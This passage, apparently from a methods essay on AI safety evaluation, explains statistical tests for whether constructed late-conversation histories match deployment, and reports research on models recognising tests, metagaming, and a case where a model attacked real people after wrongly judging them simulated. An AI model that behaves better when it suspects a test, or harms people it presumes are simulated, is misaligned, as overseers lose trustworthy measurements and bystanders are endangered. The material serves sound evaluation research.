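3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
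4. Measure its accuracy on the histories set aside.

If constructed and deployment histories come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have an accuracy near 50% on held-out histories. Accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the two sets differ. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), chance accuracy on $n$ held-out items is roughly normal, with mean $\frac{1}{2}$ and variance $\frac{1}{4n}$. With 1,000 held-out histories, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so 52% could easily be luck, but 55% almost certainly isn't. Histories from the same user should all go on the same side of the train/test split, or the classifier may learn to recognise the user.

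The kernel test needs no classifier. A kernel $k$ is a function that scores how similar two histories are, usually by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two real histories and $z$ and $z'$ two constructed ones. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z)$$

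If the average similarity is 0.60 among real histories, 0.70 among constructed ones and 0.58 across the two sets, the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.14. It would be about zero if the distributions were the same. The tester can shuffle the "real" and "constructed" labels many times and recompute the figure to see how often chance produces a value of at least 0.14. The constructed histories are also more similar to each other than the real ones are, a sign that the generator produces too little variety.

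The kernel test uses every history, whereas the classifier test has to set some aside, which is a drawback when real late histories are scarce. But the kernel test's result depends on the kernel. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) describes the kernel discrepancy as the largest difference in averages over a restricted class of functions. A model's failure rate may not belong to that class, because one sentence at turn 40 can change what the model does at turn 300 while barely changing the history's embedding.

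### What a classifier's accuracy implies about failure rates

Let $P$ again be the distribution of histories in deployment and $g$ the distribution that the tester's generator produces. If a classifier labels the histories in some set $A$ as real and the rest as constructed, its accuracy on balanced samples is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - g(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(A) - g(A)\big]$$

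The best possible classifier puts into $A$ every history that is more probable in deployment than in the test. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that most practical classifiers try to approximate this one, the Bayes classifier. For it, $P(A) - g(A)$ equals the *total variation distance* $TV$, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of histories. Hence

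$$TV = 2a_{\text{best}} - 1$$

This distance also limits the error in any failure rate. Since $f(h)$ lies between 0 and 1,

$$\left|\sum_h P(h) f(h) - \sum_h g(h) f(h)\right| \le TV$$

The gap is widest if the model always fails on the histories in $A$ and never fails elsewhere.

If the best possible classifier can tell constructed histories from deployment ones with 52.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, the failure rates on the two could still differ by 5 percentage points. That might be tolerable for a failure that happens 30% of the time. But if a model fails after one constructed history in 10,000, its failure rate in deployment could be as high as about 5%, or 500 times the measured rate. Guaranteeing that the deployment rate is at most twice the measured one would require a best possible accuracy of no more than 50.005%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 600 million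 held-out histories.

The bound also assumes the best possible classifier, which is not available in practice. A real classifier that reaches 52.5% shows only that the distance is at least 5 points, and it may be much larger. In *ConvApparel*, part of Google's work on shopping assistants, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell human customers' conversations from simulated ones. A classifier trained on one simulator's conversations detected only about 4% of another's. They also found that language models without special training are often poor at this task, so asking a chatbot to identify simulated conversations is a weaker test than training a classifier.

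High accuracy doesn't show that the failure rates differ, either. If constructed histories never contain typing errors, a classifier may reach nearly 100% accuracy. The bound then places almost no limit on the gap, even though typing errors may have no effect on the failure. These tests are therefore more useful for finding faults in a generator than for certifying it. The tester can identify what distinguishes the constructed histories from real ones, fix it and train the classifier again. Williams and colleagues similarly used agents over eight rounds to improve both their tool simulator and the judge that tried to detect it.

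#### Choosing what to compare

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users from the public WildChat collection with 24 simulators given the same goals. A language model described each user's behaviour, such as how they phrased requests and reacted to answers. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. They measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

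Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the closest one on writing had been trained on overlapping data. The comparison between two groups of real users is worth copying because it gives a baseline for judging whether a difference like 0.246 is large.

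When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. The simulated users had the same goals as the real ones and so used similar words, which hid the difference in behaviour. A test may therefore find no gap because it compares the wrong features.

An average over all conversations can hide a gap too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels real and simulated dialogues on eight dimensions and checks whether behaviour varies by topic in the same way in both. For example, real users may mention their relationships more often when they talk about mental health than when they talk about code, and a good simulator should reproduce that difference. Testers could run the same check across history lengths instead of topics.

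### Comparing behaviour in matched states

Comparing failure rates directly takes far less data, because only differences that affect the failure matter. The tester pairs real late histories with constructed ones that share features such as length, task and number of compactions, then runs the same model from both. If the model fails in about 10% of these states, roughly 770 runs on each side give a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points for the difference. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, an interval of plus or minus half that rate takes about 300,000 runs on each side.

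Both figures hold only if each run starts from a separate history, because continuations of one history tend to succeed or fail together. A small study can miss a large gap, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the states match. The tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

If the constructed sample has the wrong mix of situations, the tester can reweight it. Suppose the support agent has promised a refund earlier in half of the constructed histories, but logs show such a promise in only 4% of real ones. If the agent fails in 12% of the runs with a promise and 1% of those without, the raw failure rate is 6.5%. The reweighted rate is

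$$0.04 \times 12\% + 0.96 \times 1\% = 1.44\%$$

This is right only if constructed promises cause failures about as often as real ones do, so the matched comparison has to come first.

A classifier can extend this to many features at once. Let $s(h)$ be its estimate, after training on equal numbers of each kind, of the probability that $h$ is real. Then

$$\frac{P(h)}{g(h)} \approx \frac{s(h)}{1 - s(h)}$$

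A constructed history that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be real gets a weight of 4, and one it rates as 20% likely gets 0.25. Invented histories don't come with known weights, so these are estimates, and they are only as good as the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier identifies almost every constructed history, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few runs determine the result. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of real history that the generator never produces. Williams and colleagues suggest a safer variant for future work, which is to oversample the real conversations most likely to cause failures and then correct for the oversampling.

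A match with one model may not hold with the next, because users react to what a model does. To test for this, Meshi and colleagues had people shop with a helpful assistant and with a deliberately unhelpful one. People reported frustration more often with the unhelpful assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38). A simulator built from conversations with the helpful assistant should show a similar change when tested with the unhelpful one. The simulators that used human data adapted more realistically than one that had only a written prompt.

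Comparing a forecast of a model's behavior with what happens after release, as OpenAI did with its replays of ChatGPT conversations, tests the histories, the environment and the grader together. The comparison comes too late to inform that release, but it shows how much to trust the next forecast.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It can make a constructed state misleading even when the history is accurate, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test. Williams and colleagues measured it with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 each full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitoring models to search the original reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which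 is any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model.

| Source of the conversations | Detector called it an evaluation | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
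| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector's figure was between 98.9% and 100% on all the traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for evaluations were mainly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

The gap between 5.38% and 5.12% is statistically significant because the samples were so large, but it has little practical importance. This is good evidence that replayed conversations contain few of the cues that reveal ordinary tests. GPT-5.2 might still have been able to tell replayed conversations from real ones, since nobody trained the detector on examples of both. The two sets could also have the same share of suspicious cases and differ in other ways. Because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, the comparison leaves out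 any cues that another model's writing might add.

#### Agents in a test environment

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated two things that can make an agent suspect it is being tested, the task it receives and the environment it works in. They took logs of their own staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise each task, and reran the tasks in a test environment where another model simulated the user and the tools. They then showed Claude models one real and one simulated run and asked which was more likely to be the evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

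Accuracy below 50% can also reveal a difference, because a model that picks the wrong run 60% of the time separates real from simulated runs as well as one that picks correctly 60% of the time. The 62% may also partly reflect writing style, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all the real runs, while each judging model produced its own simulated ones.

When the researchers used the same environment for scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models rated those runs as more test-like than real runs. Souly and colleagues consider this suspicion partly unavoidable, since models rarely get such high-stakes tasks in real use. They argue that it does no harm if the same tasks would raise the same suspicion in deployment. Checking whether they would requires real high-stakes runs, which are scarce.

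#### Newer models

More recent models much more often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test. Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested can miss cases.

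Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. In its audit, a judge model gave 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's a score that Anthropic defines as test awareness linked to a concrete choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card doesn't show whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

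The objection matters because the effect can be large. Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of constructed runs, the measured failure rate is 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real sessions, the failure rate in deployment is 9.6%, about seven times as high.

Testers can't reliably measure how suspicion affects behaviour by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, because the strangest scenarios probably cause both more suspicion and different behaviour. Removing one cue, such as an obviously invented email address, from a random half of the runs works better. If suspicion falls and failures rise, the original test made the model look too safe.

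Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. During one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers reran the situation in simulation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Because models can suspect a simulation in real use, testers have to measure suspicion there as well.

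### Why passing a short test proves little about long histories

Few of these studies cover long-run states. Meshi and colleagues' conversations average between three and four turns, and most WildChat conversations are that short or shorter. Williams and colleagues average their evaluation awareness rates over conversations of all lengths.

Small differences between simulated and real users add up over a long conversation, so they become easier to detect. In the earlier example, where real users object in 2% of their turns and simulated ones in 1%, the best classifier that only counts objections is right 53% of the time after seven turns and 77% after 300. The total variation distance between the two distributions of objection counts rises from about 6 points to 53. A two-sample test therefore has to use histories as long as those in the safety test.

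### Checks to report

A tester who publishes results from constructed late states could report at least the following:

1. The accuracy of a trained classifier on held-out real and constructed histories of the same length, with the accuracy for two sets of real histories as a baseline. With 200 of each kind and half set aside, the test reliably detects an accuracy of about 59%, which corresponds to a distance of 18 points.
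2. The model's failure rates in matched real and constructed states, with a confidence interval for the difference and the largest acceptable gap, fixed in advance.
3. The share of real late histories that have no counterpart in the constructed sample and, if the tester reweighted the results, the effective sample size.
4. How often the model suspects a test in constructed and in real states, and how its failure rate changes when the tester removes a cue.
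5. A forecast of the failure rate at late turns, written before release, and the rate measured afterwards.

Testers without logs can still run the experiment with cues and try the classifier on public chats, although those are mostly short.
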